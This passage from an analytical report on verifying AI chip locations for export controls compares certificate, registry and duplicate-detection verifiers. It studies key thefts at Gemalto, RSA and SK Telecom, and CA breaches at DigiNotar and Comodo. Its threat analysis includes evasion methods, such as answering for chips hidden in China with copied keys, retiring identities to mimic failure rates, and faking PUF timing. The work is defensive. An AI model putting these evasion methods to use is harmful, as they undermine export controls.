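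| Certificates for chips that do not exist | Accepts: the CA signed them | Rejects, unless the registry copies its entries from the CA | Same result as the registry verifier, because there is no original chip to reply from elsewhere |
| CA signing key | Accepts: the forged signatures are valid | Rejects: the thief's keys are not in the registry | Rejects, for the same reason |
| Write access to the registry | Rejects: the thief's keys have no certificates | Rejects, for the same reason | Rejects, for the same reason |
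| CA signing key and write access | Accepts | Accepts: the thief can register the new keys | Accepts, if the impersonated chips stay silent or never existed |

A thief with a stolen CA key can forge a certificate with any serial number, but can't derive the private key that matches the public key already in the registry. The forged certificate therefore has to use a new key pair, and it will fail the registry check unless the thief also alters the registry.

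Misusing a working CA can be more effective against a registry than stealing the CA's key. In Richardson's account of on-chip generation, the manufacturer's asset database receives each new certificate. If the registry automatically takes its entries from that database, an insider's extra request produces both a certificate and a matching entry, while a certificate forged elsewhere with a stolen key produces no entry. The registry is therefore an independent check only if its entries come from another source, such as the machine that tested the chip, or if somebody compares the number of certificates with the number of finished chips.

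A fuller registry would stop more of these tricks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests recording each chip's identifier, its buyer and the country where it is in use. It also treats chips that never report their location, or stop reporting it, as suspicious. The verifier would then know which serial numbers should reply from Malaysia, and certificates for invented chips could not stand in for the missing chips. But write access to the registry would become more useful on its own, because an insider could mark the smuggled chips as scrapped and the verifier would no longer expect them to reply.

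*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a similar government registry of serial numbers and owners. Neither description includes the chips' public keys. Without them, a thief with the CA key could forge certificates with registered serial numbers, and the registry would not reveal the fraud. Adding a public key to each entry would cost very little.

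### An example with 2,000 copied keys

In this illustrative example, an insider copies 2,000 device keys and the smuggler loads them onto a server in the Malaysian data centre. Real smuggling operations can involve more chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. At that price, 2,000 chips would be worth about $75 million.

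Suppose the insider could get only the keys of 2,000 chips that an honest company runs in Frankfurt. Those chips keep replying from Frankfurt while the server uses the stolen keys to reply from Malaysia. The certificates are genuine and the public keys match the registry, so the certificate and registry verifiers accept all 2,000 replies from Malaysia. The duplicate verifier receives 4,000 replies for 2,000 identities. Even if only 1% of the Frankfurt chips contacted the verifier, about 20 duplicates would appear, and one confirmed duplicate is enough to show that a key has leaked.

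Phone companies used the same idea in the 1990s, when criminals programmed the identification numbers of customers' mobile phones into other handsets. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes two tests. One looked for calls on the same account that overlapped in time, and the other looked for journeys too fast to be possible, such as a call from Los Angeles 20 minutes after one from New York. Chips in data centres rarely move, so a verifier could be stricter. A chip that replies from Frankfurt on Monday and Malaysia on Wednesday needs an explanation, even though someone could have flown it there in that time.

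These tests need a separate key for each chip. Richardson notes that smartphones often share an attestation key with a large batch of other phones, so that nobody can use it to track one owner. With a shared key, replies from two places would be normal.

Location doesn't help detect a copy that is close to the original, but a signature counter might. The device adds one to a number each time it signs and includes the number in the signed message. If the copy and the original both keep signing, one of them will eventually send a number that is too low.

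Most of the small security keys that people use to log in to websites have such a counter, but its record is poor. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) reports that websites have treated a mismatch only as a passing error, and that there was no known case of a counter catching an attack. According to the login standard quoted in *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter*, a mismatch also doesn't show which device is the copy. Nor do replies from two places. The verifier learns that a key has leaked, but someone then has to inspect the machines to find the copy.

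Now suppose the copied keys belong to the smuggled chips. The smuggler runs the 2,000 chips in China behind a firewall that blocks all contact with the verifier, and the server in Malaysia answers for them using the copied keys. Each identity appears only once, always in the approved place, with a genuine certificate and a public key that matches the registry, so all three verifiers accept the replies. A registry of buyers and countries would not help, because these chips are supposed to be in Malaysia.

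The smuggler could divert the chips before they reach the Malaysian data centre. Location checks begin only after someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so they would not detect a diversion in transit. Each identity's first reply would then come from the copy, and the verifier would have no earlier timings from the real chip for comparison.

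Fawcett and Provost described a milder form of this problem. Their two tests worked poorly for customers who rarely used their phones, and a smuggled chip never contacts the verifier at all. Phone fraud also had a victim who would see strange calls on the next bill and complain, but here the smuggler owns the chips and has no reason to complain.

Failure rates might expose a careless smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45 per cent of them a year, equivalent to about nine a year in a fleet of 2,000. If chips fail independently, the chance that a real fleet of that size needs no replacements in a year is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. A year of unbroken replies from all 2,000 identities would therefore look suspicious, but a smuggler who had read the same study could retire nine identities a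 year. The low failure rate also makes the copies worth paying for, because without them the smuggler could pass off only a handful of chips that didn't reply as failures, not all 2,000.

Asking for the chips themselves would work better. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If all 2,000 chips are in China, the first request should expose the scheme. If only 100 are there, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 64 per cent of the time.

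Inspecting the data centre is less certain. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming serial numbers by requesting a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip. That would expose an ordinary replica, but not necessarily one containing a small computer that held the missing chip's key. To expose that kind of replica, the inspector would also have to set a calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time.

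### When the verifier needs the secret too

In all these cases the verifier holds only public keys. In a symmetric system, such as the one SIM cards use, the verifier also holds the device's secret. It sends a nonce, and the device calculates

reply = HMAC(secret, nonce).

The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results. The calculation is fast and simple, but anyone who can check a reply can also produce one.

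With symmetric secrets, the verifier's database is as valuable to a thief as the factory's, because the thief only has to read it. Someone who copies a registry of public keys still can't sign anything, and has to change entries to get any use from it. Somebody might notice those changes by comparing the registry with a backup. Thieves have stolen symmetric secrets from makers of SIM cards and login tokens.

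Symmetric secrets are also exposed for longer. A manufacturer that injects private keys can delete its copies soon after writing them into the chips, but a symmetric secret has to remain available to the verifier for as long as the chip is in service, which could be years.

A location check uses servers in several cities, so it could increase the number of copies of the secrets. If ten servers check replies themselves, there are ten databases to protect. The servers could instead time the replies and forward them to be checked against one central database, but that database would still hold every secret. If two governments wanted to check the same chips, each would need the secrets, and either could forge replies that the other would accept. The replies would also be weak evidence in court, since the verifier could have forged them.

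Public-key signatures avoid these problems only if nobody keeps the secret used to derive the private key. Intel's store of provisioning secrets, and any similar store at AMD, needs as much protection as a symmetric key database, although the companies don't have to share the secrets with every verifier.

A system without stored keys can have the same weakness, for example if it uses physical unclonable functions (PUFs) and the manufacturer records their responses. Tee and Happel propose a similar test for ordinary GPUs, based on how small hardware differences affect the order in which a GPU's processing units update a shared counter. In a trial with 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match from two runs was right every time.

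A copy of the recorded results would also defeat the timing check. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds on the real GPU, but a computer with the copy could look up the answer almost at once. It could then delay its reply so that it arrived when expected, which would let the smuggler answer from China without leaving a computer in Malaysia.

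## What happened when SIM and token key databases were stolen?

A SIM card identifies a phone to its mobile network with a symmetric secret, so the network has to keep a copy. The key-fob tokens used for remote office logins work the same way. Thieves have stolen both kinds of secret in bulk. British and American spies intercepted SIM keys being sent to mobile operators in 2010 and 2011, intruders broke into the token maker RSA in 2011, and in 2025 someone copied the key database of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator.

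The intruders in these thefts broke into computers and used the access they found there, which gave them much the same opportunities as a corrupt insider, with less risk of arrest. The public accounts don't mention a bribed employee.

### How SIM keys reached the operators

Each SIM holds a permanent secret called Ki. When a phone connects, the network sends a random number, and the SIM combines it with Ki and returns the result. The network compares that result with its own calculation. The same two inputs also produce a temporary key that encrypts the call between the phone and the mast. The random number travels over the air unencrypted, so an eavesdropper who has Ki can work out the temporary key and listen in.

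Operators rarely make their own SIMs and instead buy them with the keys already loaded, according to The Intercept's (2015) report on the thefts. The largest supplier was Gemalto, which made about 2 billion cards a year for some 450 operators. The cards travelled as freight, including a 2011 shipment of 450,000 from Gemalto's plant in Mexico to Deutsche Telekom. A file with the matching keys was sent separately, sometimes by courier but more often by email or FTP, an old method of sending files over the internet.

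Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, sought those files with help from its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). The evidence comes from secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to The Intercept. Spies could also listen to a modern phone by jamming the 3G and 4G signals, so that it fell back to the weaker 2G system, and then getting it to connect to a fake mast, but jamming leaves traces that a foreign security service might notice. With a copy of Ki, the agencies could silently record a phone's traffic and decrypt it at any time. Ki stays the same for the life of the card, so a stolen key also decrypts calls recorded before the theft.

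GCHQ found the files by searching the email of staff at SIM makers, operators and equipment suppliers for technical terms that tend to accompany a key transfer. It scored more than 150 addresses and read the email of the highest-scoring ones more closely. An employee of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, had the highest score. GCHQ also noticed a Gemalto employee in Thailand who was sending encrypted files, which it took as a sign that the contents might be valuable.

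Many SIM makers protected the key files with encryption that GCHQ could break, and some occasionally used none. In one two-week trial, the agency read the email of 130 people and got nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to phones in 10 countries. In another, it got 85,000 keys from six email addresses. By June 2010 it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia, although Somali operators were not on its list of interests, and it passed them to the NSA. The Intercept reports that GCHQ collected millions of keys in three months of 2010, but the counts it quotes add up to fewer than 400,000, so the larger figure is hard to check.

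The method failed against Pakistani operators, which were priority targets. GCHQ already had some keys from two of them, but its automated system collected no more, and its analysts suspected the operators had switched to a safer way of transferring keys. This is the best evidence in the documents that a fairly ordinary precaution worked against a very capable attacker.

GCHQ also tried to get inside Gemalto itself. It planted malware on several of the company's computers and, according to one slide, believed it had Gemalto's "entire network". In 2011 it began another operation against employees in France, to reach the central data stores at headquarters, and in Poland, to get into the factories where Gemalto wrote keys to cards. GCHQ was preparing similar operations against Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor.

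### Gemalto's reply and its critics

Gemalto learned of the thefts in February 2015, about five years after the first ones, when The Intercept asked it for comment. Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) published the results of an internal investigation. It accepted that GCHQ and the NSA had probably attacked it, and it matched the documents to two serious incidents it had recorded. In June 2010 it had caught someone spying on the office network at a French site. In July 2010 someone had sent an operator fake emails that appeared to come from Gemalto and carried a malicious attachment. Gemalto had also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt regularly with customers. It had not identified the attackers at the time.

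The company denied that a mass theft was possible. It said that the attackers had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and that the separate networks used for making SIMs showed no sign of a breach. It had introduced a secure system for sending keys to customers well before 2010 and departed from it only in exceptional cases.

Security specialists thought the investigation was far too quick. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, said that nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex company so quickly, according to The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015). Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union suspected that Gemalto had merely asked its security team which attacks they remembered detecting. The objection is strong because Gemalto relied partly on its own records of attempted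 attacks, which are least likely to include a successful operation by two of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies.

Gemalto's separation of office and production networks would also presumably not have protected a key file if an employee had made one of those rare exceptions and emailed it to a customer. The email would probably have passed through the office network, and the attackers had targeted the people who talked to customers.

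The two sides also disagreed about what stolen keys could do. Gemalto said they would expose only 2G calls, because someone with the keys to a 3G or 4G card still could not connect to the network. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called this flatly wrong, since no encryption withstands the theft of its keys. Green seems to have the stronger argument, because an eavesdropper who records a call doesn't need to connect to the network. The usual 3G and 4G algorithm also uses a second value chosen by the operator, so a thief with Ki alone could not decrypt the calls. But a thief who can steal one secret from an operator or its supplier may well be able to steal the other.

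Gemalto's claim that much of the evidence concerned other companies was better supported. It had never sold SIMs to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one that lost 300,000 keys. It also pointed to a GCHQ table in which SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of 1,719 exchanges of keys, about 2 per cent. If that is typical, most of the leaks came from operators and others who handled the keys, and the second copy of each key was in more danger than the first. But the table covers a trial based on intercepted messages, so it can't show what GCHQ later took, if anything, from inside Gemalto.

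The published documents leave that last point open, and Gemalto did not pursue it in court. Its chief executive said that the company's conclusions would be hard to prove legally and that suing a state was slow and expensive. Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards, and China Mobile and the Australian privacy commissioner opened inquiries. Gemalto argued that any stolen 2G keys would not have stayed useful for long, because most SIMs in the countries concerned were prepaid cards that lasted three to six months. That argument is fair for SIMs but does not extend to AI chips, whose device keys have to stay secret for years.

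### RSA and the login tokens

RSA's SecurID token is a small device with a screen that shows a new number at regular intervals. An employee types the number into a login page, normally along with a PIN. The number looks random but can't be, because the login server has to know what it should be, as Ullrich (2011), in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, pointed out. Lecture slides from Boston University give the calculation as

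token code = H(seed, time, serial number),

where H is a one-way function and the seed is a secret unique to the token. The server holds a copy of the seed and does the same calculation. Anyone else with the seed, the serial number and a clock can do it too.

The attack on RSA began with an email about a recruitment plan, which went into a junk folder. It contained one line of text and an attached file. According to researchers at the security company F-Secure, cited in ITPro's *The file that helped hack RSA found*, when an employee opened the file, it installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer and access to every network drive the employee could use.

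RSA detected the attack while it was still going on, which is unusual. In *Written Testimony* for the House intelligence committee, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello (2011), cited a Verizon finding that in 86 per cent of the breaches it studied, the victim heard about the breach from somebody else. Coviello had an interest in making this point. Early detection allowed RSA to warn its customers on 17 March 2011, the same month as the theft, but the attackers had already taken the data.

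In that warning, RSA admitted that some of the stolen information related to SecurID. It said it was confident that the information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, though an attacker might use it as part of a broader attack. This carefully worded claim may have been accurate, because someone with a full set of seeds would still need to know which employee had which token, and that employee's PIN. But customers deciding whether to replace their tokens could not tell from the warning whether the seeds had been stolen.

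On 2 June 2011, eleven weeks after disclosing the theft, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempt to break into the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). RSA then offered new tokens to customers whose main concern was protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*, and RSA had still not explained exactly what the thieves took.

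The Boston University slides list outsiders' three main theories about what was stolen: the seeds, the software's source code, or a master key from which RSA generated the seeds. The source code looks the least likely to have been enough by itself. SecurID used a well-known public cipher, so its security was supposed to depend on the seeds, and reading the code would not reveal the numbers a particular token displayed. Ullrich concluded, based on Lockheed's statement, that the thieves must have got enough to predict those numbers, which points to the seeds or something that generates them.

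RSA did not say how many tokens the theft affected. Dark Reading's *RSA Breach Leaves Customers Bracing For Worst* reports that RSA had shipped about 25 million by then, which gives a rough upper limit. Theft of a master key might also have exposed tokens that RSA had not yet made.

The harm to customers is also in dispute. Coviello testified in October 2011 that RSA knew of only one attack on another organisation that had used the stolen information, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful. Five months later Alexander (2012), the head of US Cyber Command, told senators in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* that at least one defence contractor had fallen victim to people with counterfeit credentials, and that intruders had breached the systems of some users outside the Defense Department soon after the theft. Alexander probably had better information than RSA, and he had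 no commercial interest in the tokens. But his statement is imprecise about the technology. It refers to stolen "certificates", which SecurID tokens don't use, and to a compromised algorithm, so it is risky to rely heavily on its exact wording.

Cyber Command had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced without waiting to find out what had been stolen, and Alexander reported no intrusions into the department's networks connected with the theft. At the same hearing he blamed China, according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). This matters for chip exports because the government most interested in getting restricted AI chips may already have stolen authentication secrets from an American manufacturer.

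### SK Telecom's unencrypted keys

A mobile operator's copy of its SIM keys is as useful to a spy as the manufacturer's copy. The Intercept reported that Australia's signals intelligence agency took about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator in 2013. Attackers stole many more from SK Telecom in 2025, and two Korean government investigations have made that theft the best documented of the three cases.

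An operator keeps its SIM keys in a home subscriber server, a database the network checks when a phone connects. According to the regulator's timeline in Financial News, intruders first entered SK Telecom's internal network in August 2021 and installed malicious programs on several servers. In June 2022 they installed more in a customer authentication system. On 18 April 2025 they copied 9.82 gigabytes of data from the home subscriber server.

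In the first investigation of the SK Telecom breach, a team led by the Ministry of Science and ICT checked 42,605 servers and found 33 types of malware on 28 of them (Daum News, *SK Telecom ordered to waive cancellation fees after data breach*). The stolen data included 26.96 million subscriber identities, the numbers networks use to tell SIMs apart (Frontier Enterprise, *Nearly 27M SIM card info leaked in SK Telecom breach*). In the second investigation, the privacy regulator counted 23,244,649 affected users and confirmed that their SIM authentication keys were among the data (The Asia Business Daily, *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results*, 2025). There are more SIMs than users because smart watches and other connected devices have them too.

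Basic security failures at SK Telecom made the intruders' work easier. CyberInsider lists the failures that the regulator found. SK Telecom had not properly separated its internal management network from the internet. It stored passwords for important servers unencrypted, and its key database answered queries without authenticating the requester. Some machines ran operating systems with a flaw that could have been patched since 2016. SK Telecom also kept more than 26 million SIM keys unencrypted, while its two rivals encrypted theirs, LG U+ since 2011 and KT since 2014.

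Encryption would have made the stolen file useless only if the decryption key was stored elsewhere, such as in an HSM. Even then, the network needs a phone's Ki whenever the phone connects, so intruders who controlled a working server might have been able to make it decrypt keys one by one, though this would have been slower and more noticeable than copying a database. Encrypting keys also doesn't keep intruders out. The PIPC, South Korea's privacy regulator, later found malware on 38 of KT's servers, including BPFDoor, which investigators had also found at SK Telecom.

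Korean officials and SK Telecom at first thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would clone a customer's SIM, because they believed the intruders had not taken any IMEIs, the 15-digit serial numbers that identify handsets. Investigators then found that they could not rule out a leak of IMEIs. According to The Korea Times (2025), a ministry official responded that phone manufacturers considered cloning impossible with an IMEI alone, and that SK Telecom's improved fraud detection would block a cloned phone anyway.

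The manufacturers' assurance doesn't address the fact that the thieves also had the SIM keys. The fraud detection system is a better defence because SK Telecom could see when a SIM's identity appeared in the wrong handset and refuse it service. In July the ministry said it had found no evidence of harm from cloned SIMs, according to Daum News' *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*.

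Despite that finding, someone could still have used the keys. Intruders who waited more than three years before taking the database don't behave much like ordinary fraudsters. A spy who used the keys only to decrypt recorded calls would never connect a cloned phone to the network, so the fraud detection system would have nothing to find.

The investigators also lacked records for much of the period. SC Media's *Almost 27M SK Telecom SIM records compromised* (2025) reports that they saw no sign that IMEIs had leaked between 2 December 2024 and 24 April 2025, but could not tell what had happened between 15 June 2022 and 2 December 2024. Their finding therefore covers less than five months out of 34. MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025) reports that SK Telecom also breached a government order to preserve forensic data, and that the ministry planned to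 refer the company for criminal investigation.

SK Telecom offered every customer a new SIM, which is the only complete fix because it comes with a new key. U.S. Forces Korea (2025) urged its people on the network to accept the offer, and passed on the ministry's warning that criminals were sending fake offers of free replacements. By 18 May, a month after the theft, SK Telecom had replaced 2.1 million SIMs, less than 10 per cent of the total, according to The Asia Business Daily. Until their SIMs were replaced, the other customers depended on the fraud detection system.

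The privacy regulator fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won (about $91 million), a record for the agency. The company has sued to overturn the fine, according to a news report that the US Trade Representative's office published as an exhibit.

### Which lessons apply to AI chips

An AI chip that signs with a private key avoids the weakness behind all three thefts. The verifier needs only public keys, so nobody has to send it secret keys or store them for it. If SK Telecom's SIMs had worked this way, intruders who copied the operator's list of keys could not have used it to impersonate any customer.

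Some secrets remain outside the chip, though, and the SIM thefts suggest where a thief would look for them. Intel's copies of its provisioning secrets, and any similar store at AMD, would interest the kind of attacker that spent years inside SK Telecom. Factories that inject keys may keep a few days' supply on a local server. Where a silicon supplier sends batches of seeds to a device manufacturer, an attacker reading the engineers' email could steal them in transit, as GCHQ did with SIM keys. The seeds are safer if the sender encrypts them to a key inside the recipient's HSM, and GCHQ's failure in Pakistan suggests that such precautions can defeat even an intelligence agency.

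A file of chip keys would also be easier to steal unnoticed. SK Telecom's intruders had to get 9.82 gigabytes out of the network, and a security team might set an alarm for a transfer of that size. The private keys of 100,000 AI chips could fit in a 3-megabyte file, which is about 3,000 times smaller and could be sent as an email attachment.

SK Telecom had two advantages that an export authority would lack. Its customers kept using their phones, so the network could look for conflicts between a clone and the genuine SIM. A smuggler can prevent such conflicts by keeping the original chips from replying to the verifier. The network could also refuse service to a suspicious phone, but a smuggled chip in China keeps working even if the verifier rejects its replies.

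A stolen SIM key exposes calls that someone recorded before the theft, but a device key stolen from a chip already in service doesn't undermine earlier location checks, because at that time only the chip could sign the verifier's fresh nonces. If the thief copied the key at the factory, none of the chip's location checks were reliable.

The export authority would therefore want to know whether and when a theft happened, but the manufacturer might not be able to answer. Gemalto had records of two intrusions but had not identified the intruders, and the Korean investigators had no usable logs for about two and a half years. An AI chip may be in service for five years or more. To investigate a leak suspected at the end of that time, an auditor would need the factory's network and access logs from the week the key was installed. Someone would have had to decide to keep those logs before anyone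 had reason to suspect a leak.

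## What do certificate authority breaches teach?

The thieves who attacked SIM makers and RSA wanted copies of secret keys, but an intruder who can misuse a certificate authority (CA) doesn't need any device's key. The best-documented examples of such misuse come from the web, where CAs have issued false certificates several times.

A web certificate links a public key to a domain name such as google.com, much as a device certificate links one to a chip. Browsers come with a list of CAs they trust. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, puts the number of root CAs in the hundreds, and in general any of them can certify a key for any domain. If one of them certifies an eavesdropper's key for google.com, the eavesdropper can pose as Google to every browser that trusts that CA, without stealing Google's own key. Similarly, a false device certificate lets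 a laptop pass as an AI chip.

### How an intruder reached DigiNotar's signing systems

DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. It certified websites, legally binding electronic signatures and many Dutch government services. VASCO, a login-security company, bought it in January 2011 for €10 million, according to Lamandé's *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V* (2011).

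DigiNotar's signing systems looked well protected. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), describes a room that staff could enter only by passing through several locked doors and then using a hand scan and a PIN. The HSM inside would not use a CA's key until an employee had activated it with a smartcard and another PIN. DigiNotar's procedures also required two people to approve each certificate.

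The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 by breaking into two public web servers that ran outdated software. From there they reached the office network and, on 1 July, the part of the network that held the CA servers. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall rules contained many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through machines they already controlled. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), so one administrator's weak password opened all of them.

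The approval procedure didn't help, because staff recorded their approvals in a separate application and the CA software automatically signed whatever request reached it. The smartcards should have been another barrier, but DigiNotar had left the keys of many of its CAs active so that it could automate the revocation lists a CA has to sign at regular intervals. After eight days of experiments, the intruder obtained the first false certificate on 10 July without having to take a key out of the HSM.

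Fox-IT could rule out misuse of only one group of DigiNotar's keys, those used to certify electronic payments in shops. The intruder had broken into the server for those keys too, but the smartcard needed to use them had reportedly stayed in a vault the whole time. This is good evidence for keeping a root key offline. It is less useful for protecting the intermediate key on a chip production line, because fetching a smartcard from a vault for each of thousands of requests a day is impractical.

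DigiNotar earned less than €100,000 from web certificates in the first half of 2011, according to VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident*, yet its certificates could be used to spy on a whole country. A contractor that loads keys into chips for a small fee may likewise be guarding keys worth far more to an attacker than the fee is to the contractor.

### Why nobody knows what DigiNotar signed

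DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately showed a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of July that it had contained the breach.

It had missed at least one certificate, which covered every address ending in google.com. From 4 August, someone used it on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. Browsers that received the certificate checked with DigiNotar's server that it was still valid, so the server's log gives a rough count of the victims. Requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the others that Fox-IT sampled were relays that people use to hide their location. The eavesdropper could probably read victims' email and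 steal the cookies that kept them logged in.

Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it made an extra check on Google's own certificates. An Iranian user saw Chrome's warning and posted it on a Google forum on 28 August, seven weeks after the CA signed the certificate.

Until then DigiNotar's server had returned "good" to every browser that checked the certificate, the standard response for any serial number the CA had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to reject every serial number missing from its records. A chip verifier makes much the same change when it starts checking a registry as well as a revocation list. Checking serial numbers alone may not be enough, because Fox-IT thought the intruder could have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones but different keys.

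Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including some for Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Mossad. It recognised them by their implausible names, so it could easily have missed one for an ordinary Dutch business.

The logs were inconclusive because DigiNotar generally kept them on the CA servers, where the intruder had full control, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Fox-IT could use the logs as evidence that something had happened, but not to rule anything out. The logs also recorded the name on each certificate but not its serial number, which DigiNotar needed to revoke it. Fox-IT never found 198 of the 531 false certificates. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate, some of which may have resulted from software errors.

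The HSM might have provided independent evidence, but it erased its logs whenever someone switched it off. The manufacturer recommended copying them to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so. DigiNotar also had no record of when its staff had used most of the smartcards.

Fox-IT concluded that nobody could verify the total. The intruder could also have backdated certificates, so even those that appeared to predate the breach were unreliable. DigiNotar had claimed that government sites were not at risk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, but the intruder had administrator access to the server that certified them. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September and a court declared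 it bankrupt the next day, according to VASCO (2011), which had bought the company eight months earlier.

A chip maker with records this poor could not tell an export authority which certificates belonged to real chips. Every chip that the same system had certified would then come under suspicion, whether it belonged to a smuggler or an honest customer.

### Comodo and its resellers

Comodo, a much larger CA, let partner companies called registration authorities (RAs) check applicants and order certificates on its behalf. On 15 March 2011, an attacker got into one RA's account, created a new user on it, and ordered nine certificates for names that included Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) stresses that the attacker compromised neither its CA systems nor the keys in its HSMs. That is probably true, but the attacker didn't need to compromise either,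 because Comodo's systems treated the orders as coming from a partner.

Comodo found the fraud almost immediately through an internal check and revoked the nine certificates. It knew the attacker had received one of them but was unsure about the rest. Eleven days later, it blocked an attempt to misuse a reseller's account.

Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) criticised Comodo for trusting RAs whose network security it did not oversee and for signing the certificates directly with a root key. If each RA had had its own intermediate key, browsers could have rejected one RA's certificates without rejecting everyone else's. Mozilla considered telling users to stop trusting Comodo altogether but feared this would break a significant part of the legitimate web. Instead, it built the false certificates' serial numbers into new versions of its Firefox browser.

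A contractor that tests chips and sends certificate requests to the manufacturer is in much the same position as Comodo's RA, because a bribed employee or someone with a stolen password could send requests with valid credentials. Nvidia has separate CAs for each facility that makes its switch trays, which is close to what Mozilla asked of Comodo. But revoking a busy site's CA would still invalidate the certificates of every genuine device it had certified.

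Comodo attributed the attack on it to a state, partly because most of the traffic came from Iran. A hacker later claimed responsibility for both the Comodo and DigiNotar breaches and boasted of still having access to Comodo resellers, according to SecurityWeek. Fox-IT found a script at DigiNotar containing a Persian phrase that had also appeared after the Comodo attack. Someone using the name ComodoHacker also published a program signed with the private key for the false Google certificate. The signed program is strong evidence that this person was involved in the DigiNotar breach, but it doesn't show who intercepted the traffic in Iran.

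### How Certificate Transparency works

The DigiNotar breach prompted the development of Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs for web certificates. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original specification. A newer version exists, but Treitz knows of no browser that has adopted it. CT doesn't stop a CA from signing a false certificate. It aims to make the certificate useless unless the CA also publishes it, which works roughly like this:

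1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft to several logs. The draft contains the details of the final certificate and a marker that stops browsers from accepting it.
2. Each log's operator replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and signs it.
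4. The browser checks the SCTs as well as the certificate and rejects a certificate that has too few. Major browsers generally require two or three.
5. Each operator regularly adds the new entries to its log and signs a short summary of the whole log.
6. Monitors download the new entries and search them for names they care about. Anyone can run a monitor, and a domain's owner can also pay someone else to do it.

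The signed summary makes it hard for an operator to break the promise or alter the log later without detection. It comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding two different inputs with the same hash is practically impossible. Suppose a log contains four certificates with hashes h₁ to h₄. In simplified form, the operator calculates

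h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), R₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and signs R₄, the root of the tree. (This root has nothing to do with a CA's root key.)

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For the third certificate, the operator supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes the certificate to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with R₄. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates contains about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in total.

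A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. If the log grows from four certificates to seven, the old tree becomes the left half of the new one:

R₇ = H(R₄, h₅₆₇),

where h₅₆₇ summarises the three new certificates. A monitor that kept R₄ needs only h₅₆₇ to check the new root. If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four certificates, the left half would no longer be R₄ and the check would fail. Other log sizes can need a few more hashes, but the principle is the same.

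Treitz found no major browser that checks inclusion proofs itself, partly because asking a log about a certificate would reveal which site the user was visiting. Browsers therefore rely on the log operator's promise to include the certificate. A dishonest operator could sign an SCT and never add the certificate, or show one version of the log to monitors and another to a victim. Each version would pass its own consistency checks, so nobody would detect the fraud without comparing the two.

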